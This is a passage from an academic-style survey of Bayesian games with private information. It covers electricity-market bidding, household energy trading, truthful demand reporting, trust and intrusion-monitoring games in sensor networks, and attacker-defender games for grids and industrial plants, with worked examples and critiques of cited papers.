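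In the last two rows of the table, firms offer less power at higher prices. Some markets prohibit such downward-sloping supply functions. Firms there would submit fixed quantities instead, and their margins would be no higher than under quantity competition.

In equilibrium, a firm that knows its own signal and the price has all the useful information that the other firms have, so all the lost welfare comes from market power. This loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ as the market grows. But no linear equilibrium exists if costs are perfectly correlated and the signals are informative but noisy. If the price revealed the common cost, firms would ignore their own signals, so the price could not reveal it.

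Requiring a producer to offer all its capacity at a single price prevents this steepening, because the producer can no longer reduce its offer as the price rises. Holmberg and Wolak found that this requirement increases expected welfare when producers are alike before they receive private information and each has a constant cost per unit. Colombia has a similar rule for each generating unit. The requirement would work less well for plants with steeply rising costs.

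Both models suggest that publishing fuel prices, reservoir levels and similar data usually makes bidding more competitive, because each firm has less to infer. Holmberg and Wolak caution that pivotal producers will still charge a markup, however much everyone knows. They also note that their model covers a single auction, while firms that bid against each other every day could use detailed data to sustain tacit collusion.

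### Two producers joined by a line

Unlike the preceding models, *Some Bidding Games Converging to Their Unique Pure Equilibrium* (Heymann and Jofré, 2023) includes transmission losses. It models two towns, each with one producer, joined by a line. Each town needs a fixed amount $D$ of electricity, and sending $h$ units along the line loses $rh^2$ units as heat. Each producer privately knows its cost per unit and bids a price. The operator then meets demand in both towns at the lowest total payment.

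If the local producer asks for $x$ and the distant one asks for $y$, the operator sends

$$h = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{x-y}{x+y}$$

to the local town, and the local producer supplies $D - h + rh^2/2$. Suppose both towns need 100 MW and $r = 0.001$, so that sending 100 MW would waste 10. A producer that asks for 44 when its rival asks for 40 still sells about 54 MW. Without losses on the line, it would sell nothing.

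Losses therefore give each producer some protection in its own town, which makes offers higher. If both producers are known to have cost $c$, each asks for

$$\frac{c}{1 - 2rD},$$

which is 25 per cent above cost in this example. A line with half the losses would reduce the markup to 11 per cent.

With private costs, Heymann and Jofré proved that an equilibrium exists and gave conditions for it to be unique. The main condition is that multiplying every price by the same number leaves the operator's allocation unchanged, which holds here because demand is fixed. To see why this rules out a second equilibrium, suppose one existed with higher prices, and let $k$ be the greatest ratio between a producer's prices in the two equilibria at the same cost. If the rival multiplied all its lower-equilibrium prices by $k$, the producer with this ratio would raise its own price by a factor of less than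 $k$, because its cost has not risen. In the higher equilibrium, the rival's prices are at most $k$ times their lower-equilibrium values, so this producer's price must be less than $k$ times its lower-equilibrium value, which contradicts the definition of $k$.

Heymann and Jofré also proved that producers reach the equilibrium if they start by offering power at cost and keep adjusting their prices in the direction that raises expected profit. Their example requires that both producers always sell something and that the highest permitted price is less than twice the lowest. It accounts for losses but doesn't limit how much the line can carry, whereas real grids often split into separate markets when a line is full.

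### Supply functions in the laboratory

In *Information Frictions and Market Power*, Bayona, Brandts and Vives (2016) tested whether people draw the inference from prices that Vives's theory requires. In their main experiment, 144 students in Valencia acted as sellers in markets of three. Each student received a signal about their cost and named prices for a first and second unit, and a computer extended these two prices into a straight-line supply function. After each of 25 rounds, the students saw the market price and everyone's costs, offers and profits, and then joined new markets within fixed groups of 12.

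Half the students had independent costs and half had costs with a correlation of 0.6. The signals were fairly precise, with a noise variance of 0.36 times the variance of costs. Because the simulated buyer wanted a fixed quantity, price impact in the theory is

$$d = \lambda\,\frac{1+M}{n-2-M}.$$

With three sellers, this equals $\lambda$ for independent costs and about $4.4\lambda$ for the correlated costs, so correlation should have raised price impact more than fourfold.

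Correlation between costs had no detectable effect on price impact ($p = 0.42$) or market prices ($p = 1.00$). Each treatment had only six independent groups, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but the students with correlated costs were also far below the level the theory predicted. With independent costs, average behaviour was close to equilibrium.

The students' behaviour fits a simpler rule, in which sellers understand their power over the price but learn nothing about costs from it. This rule gives a price impact of $\lambda$ in both treatments. With independent costs, it coincides with the equilibrium because sellers do not need to learn from prices, so the good fit there does not show that the students could.

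Bayona and colleagues classified 91 per cent of individuals with independent costs as playing the equilibrium, but only 5 per cent of those with correlated costs. In the correlated group, 46 per cent followed the simpler rule and 48 per cent seemed to ignore their own effect on the price. The split between these two groups is uncertain because their predicted price impacts are close, at $\lambda$ and about $0.8\lambda$.

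Two further experiments tested possible explanations. In one, 24 students each received the expected values of their own and their rivals' costs, already calculated from the signal. They behaved much like the others, so difficulty with Bayes' rule was not the main cause. In the other, the signals were much noisier, and correlation did raise price impact ($p = 0.007$), perhaps because students paid more attention to the price, but the rise was much smaller than predicted.

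An earlier analysis, *Supply Function Competition, Private Information, and Market Power* (2016), interprets some students' choices more favourably, as they may have reasoned well about rivals who did not understand the theory. A seller who understands the theory but faces such rivals should choose a supply function between the two equilibria. By the last five rounds, 42 per cent of students with correlated costs were close to this best response, while 50 per cent bid almost as if their costs were uncorrelated.

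### Bids in the Texas market

Researchers can rarely check real bids against an equilibrium because they do not know the bidders' costs. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses detailed cost data to study the Texas balancing market, where the grid operator buys or sells the last 2 to 5 per cent of power needed to match demand. The study covers weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003, except hours when full transmission lines split the state into separate markets.

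In this market, a firm's private type is the quantity $Q_i$ that it has already contracted to supply at a fixed price. A firm that has sold 300 MW under contract and produces 400 benefits from a higher market price on only 100. If it produces 250, it has to buy 50 MW to honour its contracts, so it wants a low price. Writing $S_i$ for its output, $C_i'$ for its marginal cost and $R_i(p)$ for the demand its rivals leave to it at price $p$, its best supply function satisfies

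$$p - C_i'(S_i) = \frac{S_i - Q_i}{-R_i'(p)}.$$

The firm should offer power above cost when it produces more than $Q_i$, below cost when it produces less, and at cost when it produces exactly $Q_i$. Hortaçsu and Puller could therefore infer each firm's secret contract position from the point where its bid crossed its cost curve. This inference requires only that the firm know when to bid above or below cost, even if it gets the size of the markup wrong.

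They also assumed that a firm's contracts move its supply function sideways without changing its slope. Rivals' unknown contracts then move $R_i$ sideways without changing $R_i'$, so the firm can find its best output for every possible position of the curve. The resulting bid is optimal ex post, meaning that the firm would not change it after seeing its rivals' bids. It is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium strategy that firms can calculate without a prior over one another's contracts. Tests on the bids supported the assumption on average, though it failed for some firms.

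Hortaçsu and Puller then calculated how much of the available profit each firm captured, counting zero as the profit from staying out of the balancing market. Selected results are:

| Firm | Available profit per hour | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
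| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |

Firms with more at stake generally did better, but two small municipal utilities came second and third, and Central Power and Light did badly despite owning 7 per cent of the state's capacity. Most firms that did poorly submitted supply functions that were too steep. They asked such high prices for extra power, and offered such low prices to buy power instead of generating it, that the operator rarely called on them.

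Lack of information about rivals does not explain this. A firm could have calculated a best response to its rivals' combined bids from three days earlier, which were available to every trader. This would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the ex post optimum. Hortaçsu and Puller concluded that many firms had too little at stake to justify the fixed cost of a skilled trading desk, and their interviews with traders supported this. Small firms improved by about 10 per cent a year.

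Vives suggested another explanation, that small firms may have noisier information about their own costs, which could make steep bids rational. The test with three-day-old bids cannot rule this out because it relies on the researchers' own cost measurements. However, Hortaçsu and Puller point out that fuel prices and each plant's efficiency were public in Texas, which would limit such noise.

The balancing market was also a small part of these firms' business. Assuming they made as much as possible on their contracts, they captured 80 per cent of their total potential profit on average. But small firms' overly steep bids left cheaper plants idle while expensive ones ran, and this wasted more across the market than the large firms' strategic markups did.

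In a follow-up paper, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues replaced equilibrium with a cognitive hierarchy, a model in which firms differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their rivals. They used it to estimate each firm's strategic sophistication in the Texas market and again found that departures from equilibrium raised production costs. A regulator who considers only market power would miss this increase.

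Firms may need several years to learn equilibrium bidding. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research on a deregulated British electricity market in which Bayesian Nash equilibrium could explain the bids after three to four years. They argue that the equilibrium is a poor guide to bidding in auctions that happen rarely or follow a major shock.

### Households that trade with one another

A household with solar panels or a battery can sell power as well as buy it, which makes it a prosumer. Its private information is when it will need electricity and how much it will have stored or generated. In a community of hundreds of homes, no household could form beliefs about every other household's type.

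A mean-field model avoids this problem by assuming so many households that none can noticeably affect the price. Each household then needs to forecast only total supply and demand. Fabi, Nadkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing*, used this approach for a platform whose price falls as the ratio of local supply to local demand rises. They proved that households following their own interests would reach the same outcome as a central planner. This result also made the equilibrium easier to compute.

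A simulation of 1,000 households used weather and consumption data from the Paris region. The grid charged 21.46 cents per kWh at peak times and paid 8.86 cents for power sent back. Local prices often settled between 13 and 15 cents, which was better for both buyers and sellers than the grid's prices. The average daily cost per household fell from €1.24 to €0.72, a saving of 42 per cent, although one passage in the paper gives 60 per cent.

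The mean-field assumption rules out market power, which is a serious omission if a few households own most of the batteries. Suppose the platform pays $20 - q$ cents per kWh when owners sell a total of $q$ kWh in the evening, and each stored kWh is otherwise worth 8 cents to them. Owners who ignored their effect on the price would sell 12 kWh. A single owner would sell only 6, since selling more would lower the price of every kWh sold. Three competing owners would sell 9 in total.

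Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, found this kind of withholding in a model where households have batteries and changing needs. They proved that an approximate equilibrium exists when households keep their needs and battery levels private. They derived the incentive to withhold in a simpler version where everyone can see both. To measure its effects, they trained a neural network to trade for each household and checked that none could gain much by changing its strategy alone.

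Strategic trading raised the community's cost of dealing with the grid by about 6 per cent, compared with the case where households took prices as given. Most of this increase disappeared when three owners shared the storage instead of one owner holding it all. A household without its own equipment still saved about 40 per cent on its annual bill by joining the platform, and strategic trading reduced that saving by only about 8 per cent.

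Letting households see past prices more than doubled the welfare loss from market power, even though it helped price-taking households coordinate. Greater transparency can therefore have the opposite effect here from the one Holmberg and Wolak found for generators' costs. A battery owner can use past prices to work out when withholding will be most profitable, whereas cost data mainly reduce a generator's guesswork.

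### Truthful reports of demand

Buyers have private information too. Participants in the day-ahead market report how much electricity they expect to need the next day, and the operator schedules generators to match. A second market settles the differences between reported and actual demand in real time. In *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) examine why participants might underreport their demand.

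Suppose power costs 50 per MWh in the day-ahead market and 60 in real time, and one more MWh of shortfall would require a more expensive plant and raise the real-time price to 90. A consumer who hides 1 MWh of demand in the day-ahead market has to buy it in real time for 90 instead of 50, losing 40. A prosumer who is also selling 5 MWh in real time loses 40 too, but earns 150 more on its sales.

Koumpis and colleagues proved that a consumer's maximum gain from under-reporting shrinks towards zero or below as the market grows, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of participants. A prosumer's gain, however, stays above a fixed positive amount that depends on the prosumer's share of real-time generation and on how quickly the cost of that generation rises.

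To remove this incentive, they add a charge based on a scoring rule, which is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster is honest. With squared error, for example, someone who expects a demand of 10 MWh does best to report 10. The operator cannot score individual reports because it does not know how much each participant used. Instead, it forecasts the total imbalance with and without a participant's report, and charges the participant according to how the report changed the forecast's accuracy. A large enough charge makes lying unprofitable, but it also makes honest participants pay more when their needs are unusual. Both the incentive to lie and this extra charge shrink as the market grows.

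The evidence that participants under-report is weaker than the theory. In three European countries, the volume sold in the day-ahead market was persistently below the electricity people used, especially at night and in the evening. Koumpis and colleagues attribute this gap to strategy because forecasting errors would go both ways. But buyers could also have obtained some of their power elsewhere, for instance through long-term contracts. The test of the new charge on market data does not settle whether participants under-report, since it starts by finding prosumers whose interests would explain the observed reports.

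Another approach changes the price of electricity instead of penalizing reports. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies demand response, in which an aggregator adjusts when and how much households consume. Each household privately knows how much it values electricity at that moment and reports an urgency level from a short menu. The aggregator then decides how much to supply. Game theorists call these reports cheap talk because households can send any of them without penalty and nobody can verify them.

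If a household values electricity at $\omega$ and receives $x$ units at a tariff of $p$ each, its payoff is

$$\omega x - \frac{\alpha}{2}x^2 - p x,$$

so it wants $x = (\omega - p)/\alpha$. The aggregator maximises the household's benefit minus the cost of supply, so it wants to provide $(\omega - C')/\alpha$, where $C'$ is the marginal cost. A tariff below marginal cost makes households want more than the aggregator would give them, and they exaggerate.

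For example, suppose one household has $\alpha = 1$ and a value $\omega$ equally likely to be anything from 12 to 16, and the marginal cost of supply is $2 + x$. The aggregator would supply $(\omega - 2)/2$ if it knew $\omega$. At a tariff of 5, the household always wants at least 7 units, which is the most the aggregator would ever supply. It therefore reports high urgency whatever its value, and the aggregator learns nothing. At a tariff of 8, two urgency levels are enough for a useful perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The household reports high urgency and gets 6.5 units if its value is above 14, and otherwise reports low urgency and gets 5.5. At exactly 14 it wants 6 units, midway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent between the reports.

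An honest report with only two levels gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing $\omega$ exactly. Setting the tariff at the average marginal cost, which is 8 here, minimises the average squared gap between what the household and the aggregator want. Munif and colleagues proved that with many different households, one tariff can minimise this gap for all those that receive power. Their result requires that the reports never change which households receive power, since each household's incentives would otherwise depend on the others' reports.

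Even a well-chosen tariff does not guarantee informative reports, because every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which households choose their messages at random and the aggregator ignores them. In simulations, the tariff recovered most of the possible benefit when households coordinated on an informative equilibrium.

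## Sensor trust: deciding which nodes to believe

An aggregator can make a household's report more honest by changing the tariff, because the household wants cheap power. Changing the tariff does not influence an intruder who has taken over a sensor, so the controller or neighbouring device that receives the sensor's messages has to decide whether to believe them. It can check on the sensor, for instance by listening to what it transmits next, but listening drains the receiver's own battery.

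A device, or node, in such a network may be honest, selfish or malicious. *Game Theory Meets Wireless Sensor Networks Security Requirements and Threats Mitigation* (Abdalzaher, Seddik and colleagues, 2016) traces selfishness to limited power. A node saves battery by sleeping without permission or dropping packets it should forward. A selfish node will cooperate if its neighbours can credibly threaten to drop its packets in return. But radio links also lose packets, and a node cannot always tell whether a packet was lost by accident or dropped on purpose. *A protocol for data availability in Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks* (Ayday and Fekri, 2010) points out that if every node copies its neighbour's last apparent move, accidental losses alone can stop traffic.

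*Mitigating Misbehavior In Wireless Networks* (Wang, 2010) proposes a more forgiving strategy. Each node switches between a cooperative state, in which it rarely drops packets, and an uncooperative one, at random after certain results. The switching probabilities make its neighbour equally well off forwarding or dropping packets, whichever state the node is in, so neither has to work out the other's state. In a simulation of 50 nodes with 1 per cent of packets lost, the network carried almost as much traffic as if every node had always cooperated.

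Retaliation does not deter a malicious node, because it benefits when packets are lost. Its neighbour therefore has to find out what type of node it is.

### The monitoring game

Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006) modelled this problem in *A Bayesian Game Approach for Intrusion Detection in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*. One node, the sender, is either honest or malicious, and only the sender knows which. A malicious sender chooses whether to attack or behave normally. The sender's neighbour chooses whether to monitor, without knowing the sender's type or choice.

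Let $w$ be the value of whatever an attack would damage, $c_a$ the cost of attacking and $c_m$ the cost of monitoring. Monitoring detects an attack with probability $d$ and raises a false alarm about normal behaviour with probability $f$. If the sender is malicious, the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first:

| | Neighbour monitors | Neighbour does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender attacks** | $(1-2d)w - c_a,\ (2d-1)w - c_m$ | $w - c_a,\ -w$ |
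| **Sender behaves** | $0,\ -fw - c_m$ | $0,\ 0$ |

The neighbour gains $w$ when it catches an attack and loses $w$ when it misses one, for an average of $(2d-1)w$. It also loses $w$ on a false alarm. An honest sender always behaves, so only the bottom row applies to it.

Suppose the neighbour gives the sender a probability $\mu$ of being malicious, and malicious senders always attack. Monitoring improves the neighbour's payoff by $2dw$ if there is an attack and costs $fw$ in false alarms if there is not, so it is not worth doing when

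$$2dw\mu < fw(1-\mu) + c_m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mu < \bar\mu = \frac{fw + c_m}{(2d+f)w}.$$

Below this threshold the game has a pure equilibrium, in which the neighbour never monitors and a malicious sender always attacks. With $w = 100$, $c_m = 4.25$, $c_a = 10$, a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 5 per cent.

Above the threshold, no pure equilibrium exists. A neighbour that always monitored would make attacks unprofitable, and once the attacks stopped it would have no reason to monitor. In the mixed equilibrium, a malicious sender attacks with probability $p$ and the neighbour monitors with probability $q$. The chance of an attack is now $\mu p$, and the neighbour is indifferent when this equals $\bar\mu$. The sender is indifferent when $w - 2dqw - c_a = 0$. Hence

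$$p = \frac{\bar\mu}{\mu}, \qquad q = \frac{w - c_a}{2dw}.$$

In the example, a neighbour with 10 per cent suspicion monitors half the time, and a malicious sender attacks half the time. If suspicion is 25 per cent, the neighbour still monitors half the time, but the malicious sender attacks only a fifth of the time. Greater suspicion therefore lowers the attack rate without changing the monitoring probability $q$. Reducing the resources needed for monitoring has the same effect.

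Wang solved a version in which attacks sometimes fail and the radio channel sometimes hides them from the neighbour. A malicious node also has to spend energy forwarding packets to keep up its disguise. The equilibrium has the same form. The neighbour has to monitor more often when the channel is less reliable or attacks are more likely to succeed.

### Updating suspicion

When the game repeats, the neighbour can learn from each check. A malicious sender sets off an alarm with probability $pd + (1-p)f$, since false alarms can also occur when it behaves. An honest sender does so with probability $f$. By Bayes' rule, suspicion after an alarm is

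$$\mu' = \frac{\mu\,[pd + (1-p)f]}{\mu\,[pd + (1-p)f] + (1-\mu) f}.$$

With the same error rates and an initial suspicion of 10 per cent, one check has these effects:

| How often a malicious sender attacks | Suspicion after an alarm | Suspicion after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 67% | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 51% | 5.8% |
| A fifth of the time | 33% | 8.4% |

A trust score calculated without considering strategy, on the assumption that bad nodes always misbehave, uses the first row. The score is too high after a node passes a check, because a malicious node that rarely attacks will usually pass. It is also too low after an alarm, because an alarm is more likely to be false if attacks are rare.

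The second error grows with repetition. In equilibrium, the first alarm raises suspicion to 51 per cent, and a malicious sender responds by attacking only about a tenth of the time. A second alarm then raises suspicion to 74 per cent. A neighbour that assumed constant attacks would by then be 97 per cent sure that the sender was malicious, and might expel an honest node that had set off two false alarms.

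Low suspicion creates a different problem because the neighbour stops checking. Two clean checks in a row lower its suspicion from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent, below the threshold for monitoring. A malicious sender can then attack every time without changing that suspicion. Wang calls the pure equilibrium impractical for this reason. Liu, Comaniciu and Man proposed running a lightweight monitor all the time to keep the beliefs up to date, with a more powerful one in reserve.

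Wang presents the mixed strategies, recalculated after each update, as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the repeated game. However, the proof compares only the payoffs in the current round, even though later rounds count equally. In the example above, attacking and behaving both earn a malicious sender zero on average while suspicion is above the threshold. Once suspicion falls below it, each attack earns 90. A patient sender would therefore behave until it had passed two checks, which takes about four rounds on average, and then start attacking. The formula for the attack rate also fails below the threshold, because it gives a probability above 1.

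The equilibrium also requires the malicious node to know how suspicious its neighbour is, which is private information. Wang therefore lets the malicious node estimate this suspicion from its own results. It knows that the neighbour was monitoring if it suffers the penalty for being caught, but it learns nothing about whether it was being watched when it behaves. In simulations, the malicious node overestimated how fast suspicion was rising. It attacked more at first and less later, and its neighbour took longer to identify it. Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) also report in *A game theoretic approach to detect and co-exist with malicious nodes* that this second layer of beliefs postpones detection.

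In the same simulations, nodes that gained less from each attack were found sooner. When an attack does little damage, monitoring is less worthwhile, so in equilibrium a malicious node can attack more often before its neighbour prefers to watch it all the time, and each extra attack is another chance to be seen. The simulated suspicion levels are averages because, in every round, Wang combines the belief of a neighbour that monitored with that of one that did not. A real node knows whether it monitored and would hold one of the two beliefs.

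### Reputation scores without a game

Many networks use a simpler statistical score. A node starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and its score is the share of successes so far:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \text{successes}}{2 + \text{successes} + \text{failures}}.$$

This score is also Bayesian. If a node delivers each packet with a fixed probability, and every value of that probability was equally likely at the start, the score is its expected value given the record. There is no game because the node's behaviour does not depend on its payoffs or on who observes it.

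A node that delivers all of its first 98 packets has a score of 0.99. If it drops the next ten on purpose, the score falls only to 0.90. An honest node that lost ten of its 108 packets to interference would have the same score. A malicious node can therefore build up a good reputation by delivering unimportant packets, then drop a few important ones with little effect on its score.

The score is also only as good as the observations behind it. The usual method is a watchdog, in which a node listens to check that its neighbour has passed a packet on. Ayday and Fekri describe two ways to fool it. A malicious node can transmit just strongly enough for the listener to hear but too weakly to reach the next node, or it can pass the packet to an accomplice that drops it. They therefore base the score on acknowledgements from the final destination. (The formula they print counts every packet sent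 where it should presumably count only the unacknowledged ones. As printed, it would hold even a perfect node at 0.5.)

Between acknowledgements, the sender in their scheme plays a monitoring game with the nodes it has chosen to forward its packets. It uses the watchdog some of the time, and sends fewer packets through any node it catches. Simulations with 100 moving nodes, up to 70 of them malicious, compared this combination with the watchdog alone, the score alone and no defence at all. As the number of malicious nodes grew, the combination delivered messages fastest and used the least energy. The watchdog alone came closest on the two measures together.

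But the comparison makes the combined scheme look better than it is. Malicious nodes attacked at every opportunity when there was no watchdog, but mostly kept to the game's lower equilibrium rate when there was one. The lower rate would be rational only if the sender monitored often enough, and the scheme's formula makes it monitor too little. With the payoffs in the simulation, a malicious node is indifferent between attacking and not attacking if the sender watches it 49 per cent of the time. Ayday and Fekri multiply this figure by the sender's suspicion, on the grounds that the node may be honest. But a malicious node knows its own type, and its payoff from attacking depends on how often the sender actually watches. At 50 per cent suspicion the sender watches 24.5 per cent of the time and each attack gives the malicious node an average payoff of 24.5, so it should attack every time, as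 it does when there is no watchdog.

### Keeping a known bad node

Wang and colleagues argue that a node may benefit from keeping a neighbour connected even after identifying it as malicious. A malicious node that does not know it has been discovered keeps forwarding packets as a disguise, which is useful in a network short of power.

Wang's dissertation gives a rule for deciding when to stop. Let $n_F$ be the number of packets the malicious node has been seen to forward and $n_A$ the number of attacks observed. If forwarding a packet saves the network $c_F$ and an attack costs it $g_A$, the coexistence index is

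$$C = n_F\,c_F - n_A\,g_A.$$

The regular node keeps its neighbour as long as $C$ stays above a chosen threshold. Suppose an attack does 20 times as much harm as forwarding a packet does good. Over 100 packets, a node that attacks 4 times adds 96 − 80 = 16 to the index, while one that attacks 5 times lowers it by 5. The break-even attack rate is 1 in 21.

The threat of isolation gives the malicious node a reason to hold back. In Wang's simulations, it attacked less often in this second game than before it was discovered. When attacks were more profitable, it attacked even less often and the arrangement lasted longer, so the network got more forwarding from the node.

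Wang also derives a formula for how long the arrangement will last, but it assigns the same probability to every sequence of attacks and forwarded packets. This is correct only for a node that attacks half the time, but the simulated nodes attacked in roughly a tenth of rounds or fewer. If a node attacks less often than the break-even rate, the index tends to rise and may never reach the threshold.

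The index leaves out the resources needed to keep monitoring the malicious node. It also assumes that every attack does the same moderate amount of damage. That assumption is reasonable for a node that relays packets, where the worst outcome is usually a lost or altered message. It is much harder to defend for a sensor that feeds a controller, because one false pressure reading might do more harm than years of correct readings could offset.

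### When control of the source is contested

A reputation takes time to build, but some devices interact only once. For example, a car may take a position reading from a roadside service it will never use again. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) proposes judging such a source by the incentives of whoever might control it. Its model covers devices that receive measurements through cloud services, and combines two games.

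The first is FlipIt, a contest in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly seize control of a service. The attacker might steal a password, and the defender might replace it. Neither sees the other's schedule. If the attacker moves $f_A$ times a month and the defender moves $f_D$ times, with $f_D \ge f_A$, the attacker controls the service for a share $f_A/(2f_D)$ of the time, because it breaks in during a fraction $f_A/f_D$ of the intervals between the defender's moves, on average halfway through.

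Let $v_A$ and $v_D$ be the values of controlling the service for the whole month, and $k_A$ and $k_D$ the costs of each move. The attacker earns $v_A f_A/(2f_D) - k_A f_A$, which is linear in $f_A$, so it will settle on a moderate frequency only if $f_D = v_A/(2k_A)$. The defender's best response satisfies $f_A = 2k_D f_D^2/v_D$. Combining these gives the attacker's share of the time,

$$p_A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k_D}{k_A}\cdot\frac{v_A}{v_D},$$

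provided that this is at most 1/2. If retaking the service costs the defender a tenth of what a break-in costs the attacker, and control is worth half as much to the attacker as to the defender, the attacker holds the service 2.5 per cent of the time.

This share becomes the device's prior in the second game, a signalling game. Whoever controls the service sends a measurement, and the device compares it with its own prediction. A measurement close to the prediction counts as low-risk and one far from it as high-risk. The device then uses or ignores the measurement. An attacker would like the device to use a measurement with a large error, but only an attacker benefits from sending one, so the device would ignore it. In the equilibrium that Pawlick and colleagues select, the attacker imitates the defender by sending measurements with errors small enough to pass as low-risk.

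The device can no longer tell the two apart, so its decision depends on the prior. Suppose the device gains 1 by using a measurement from the defender and loses 9 by using one from the attacker. It should then trust low-risk measurements if $p_A$ is below 10 per cent.

The FlipIt contest determines how far the device should trust the service, and the device's trust determines how much the service is worth controlling. Pawlick and colleagues call a solution to both games at once a Gestalt Nash equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, the device trusts each service at least some of the time. If it never trusted a service, nobody would attack that service, which would then be safe to trust. The probability of compromise therefore cannot exceed the device's threshold, here 10 per cent, however easy attacks become.

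This limit applies only if an equilibrium exists, and the paper's proof that there is always one fails in some cases. Suppose new malware cuts the attacker's cost to a tenth, so that $p_A$ rises from 2.5 to 25 per cent. The paper would have the device trust the service only part of the time, to make attacks less attractive. But in the paper's model an ignored message is worth nothing to either side, so if the device trusts half the messages, the service is worth half as much to both the attacker and the defender. Both then move half as often, and $p_A$ stays at 25 per cent.

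No level of trust is then consistent with the rest of the model. Any trust leaves $p_A$ too high to justify it, but without trust the attacks stop, which makes trust reasonable again. Pawlick and colleagues describe this cycle, but only for a device that does not randomise. An equilibrium exists if the defender still values an ignored service, perhaps because the service has other customers. Partial trust then discourages the attacker more than the defender, and some level of it lowers $p_A$ to exactly 10 per cent.

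They tested the model in a simulation where two self-driving vehicles tried to keep a set distance apart and attackers could interfere with their satellite positioning. The table summarises the cost over ten trials of each case, in thousands of units. This cost combines steering effort and deviation from the planned path. The medians come from the published results of the individual trials.

| Attackers' false readings | Vehicles' response | Average cost | Median cost |
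|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Trust everything | 191 | 158 |
| Large | Ignore high-risk readings | 43 | 42 |
| Small | Trust low-risk readings | 93 | 93 |
| Small, more frequent | Trust low-risk readings | 923 | 245 |
| Small, more frequent | Ignore one positioning signal | 133 | 135 |
| Small, with one source under heavier attack | Trust that signal sometimes | 137 | 138 |

A filter for high-risk readings works very well against attackers who do not know about it. When attackers know about the filter and adapt by sending smaller errors, the cost rises from 43 to 93. An engineer who tested the filter only against large errors would greatly overestimate its protection.

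Pawlick and colleagues report that, under more frequent attacks, trusting less reduced the average cost by a factor of at least six. Most of that gain comes from three of the ten trials, in which the trusting vehicles did extremely badly. In the median trial, the cost fell by a little less than half. Avoiding rare disasters may still be the best reason to distrust a source, but ten trials are too few to estimate how often they would happen.

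## Attack and defence in power grids and industrial plants

A node in a sensor network judges its neighbour one message at a time, but the operator of a power grid or factory may face an intruder who starts on an office computer and reaches the physical equipment much later, if at all. Meanwhile, most of the activity the operator sees could also come from a legitimate user, and the operator's precautions can disrupt legitimate work.

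Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, start with a single step of such an intrusion. A user may request wider access to a network. The defender either permits or restricts such requests, without knowing whether the user is an attacker. The payoffs when the user makes a request are as follows, with the defender's first:

| | Attacker | Legitimate user |
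|---|---|---|
| **Defender permits** | $-r_2,\ r_2$ | $r_1,\ r_1$ |
| **Defender restricts** | $r_0,\ -r_0$ | $-r_1,\ -r_1$ |

If a user makes no request, both sides get zero. Suppose $r_1 = 1$, $r_2 = 8$ and $r_0 = 10$, and legitimate users always make requests. If attackers always make requests too, restricting access is better for the defender once more than 10 per cent of users are attackers. At 20 per cent, the equilibrium is mixed. The defender restricts access 4/9 of the time, and attackers make requests 4/9 of the time.

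Legitimate users keep asking for access in this example because they get it more than half the time. If $r_2$ were larger than $r_0$, the defender would have to restrict access more than half the time to discourage attackers, and legitimate users would do better not to ask.

### An intrusion in several stages

*A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) extends this to a sequence of stages and gives the defender a hidden type as well. The user is either legitimate or adversarial. The defender is either primitive or sophisticated, with a sophisticated defender having better detection tools and more frequent staff training. At each stage $k$, both players act simultaneously, and their actions move the system from state $x^k$ to $x^{k+1}$. The state might record which computer the user has reached. Each player sees the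 other's action one stage later.

After each stage, both players use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the other's type, based on how likely each type was to have led to the new state. That likelihood depends on both players' strategies. The strategies in turn maximise the payoff from the current stage plus the value of the next state. Writing $J_i^k$ for player $i$'s payoff at stage $k$, and leaving out its own type to shorten the notation, the value of state $x^k$ is

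$$V_i^k(x^k) = \max\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i^k + V_i^{k+1}(x^{k+1})\big].$$

This expectation depends on the beliefs, so a player needs the beliefs to calculate the strategies, working backwards from the last stage. The player also needs the strategies to calculate the beliefs, working forwards from the first stage.

The access game shows why neither calculation can come first. If 20 per cent of users are attackers, a request lowers the defender's estimate of the chance that the user is an attacker to 10 per cent. A user who makes no request must be an attacker, because legitimate users always ask. In a one-stage game, being exposed in this way does the attacker no harm, and the attacker is indifferent between asking and not asking. If being trusted would benefit the attacker in a later stage, it will want to ask more often. That changes what the defender should infer from a request, and therefore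 the defender's best strategy.

Huang and Zhu's algorithm goes back and forth between the two calculations:

1. Start with a guess at the beliefs in every state.
2. Solve the last stage, then work backwards, adding the value of the next state to the payoffs of each earlier stage.
3. Work forwards, recalculating the beliefs from these strategies.
4. Stop if the strategies are still within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under the new beliefs. Otherwise, return to step 2.

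If the loop stops, it has found an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Huang and Zhu say it converges quickly but do not prove that it always stops. They save memory by basing beliefs on the current state instead of the whole history, which discards evidence whenever different actions lead to the same state.

### The Tennessee Eastman plant

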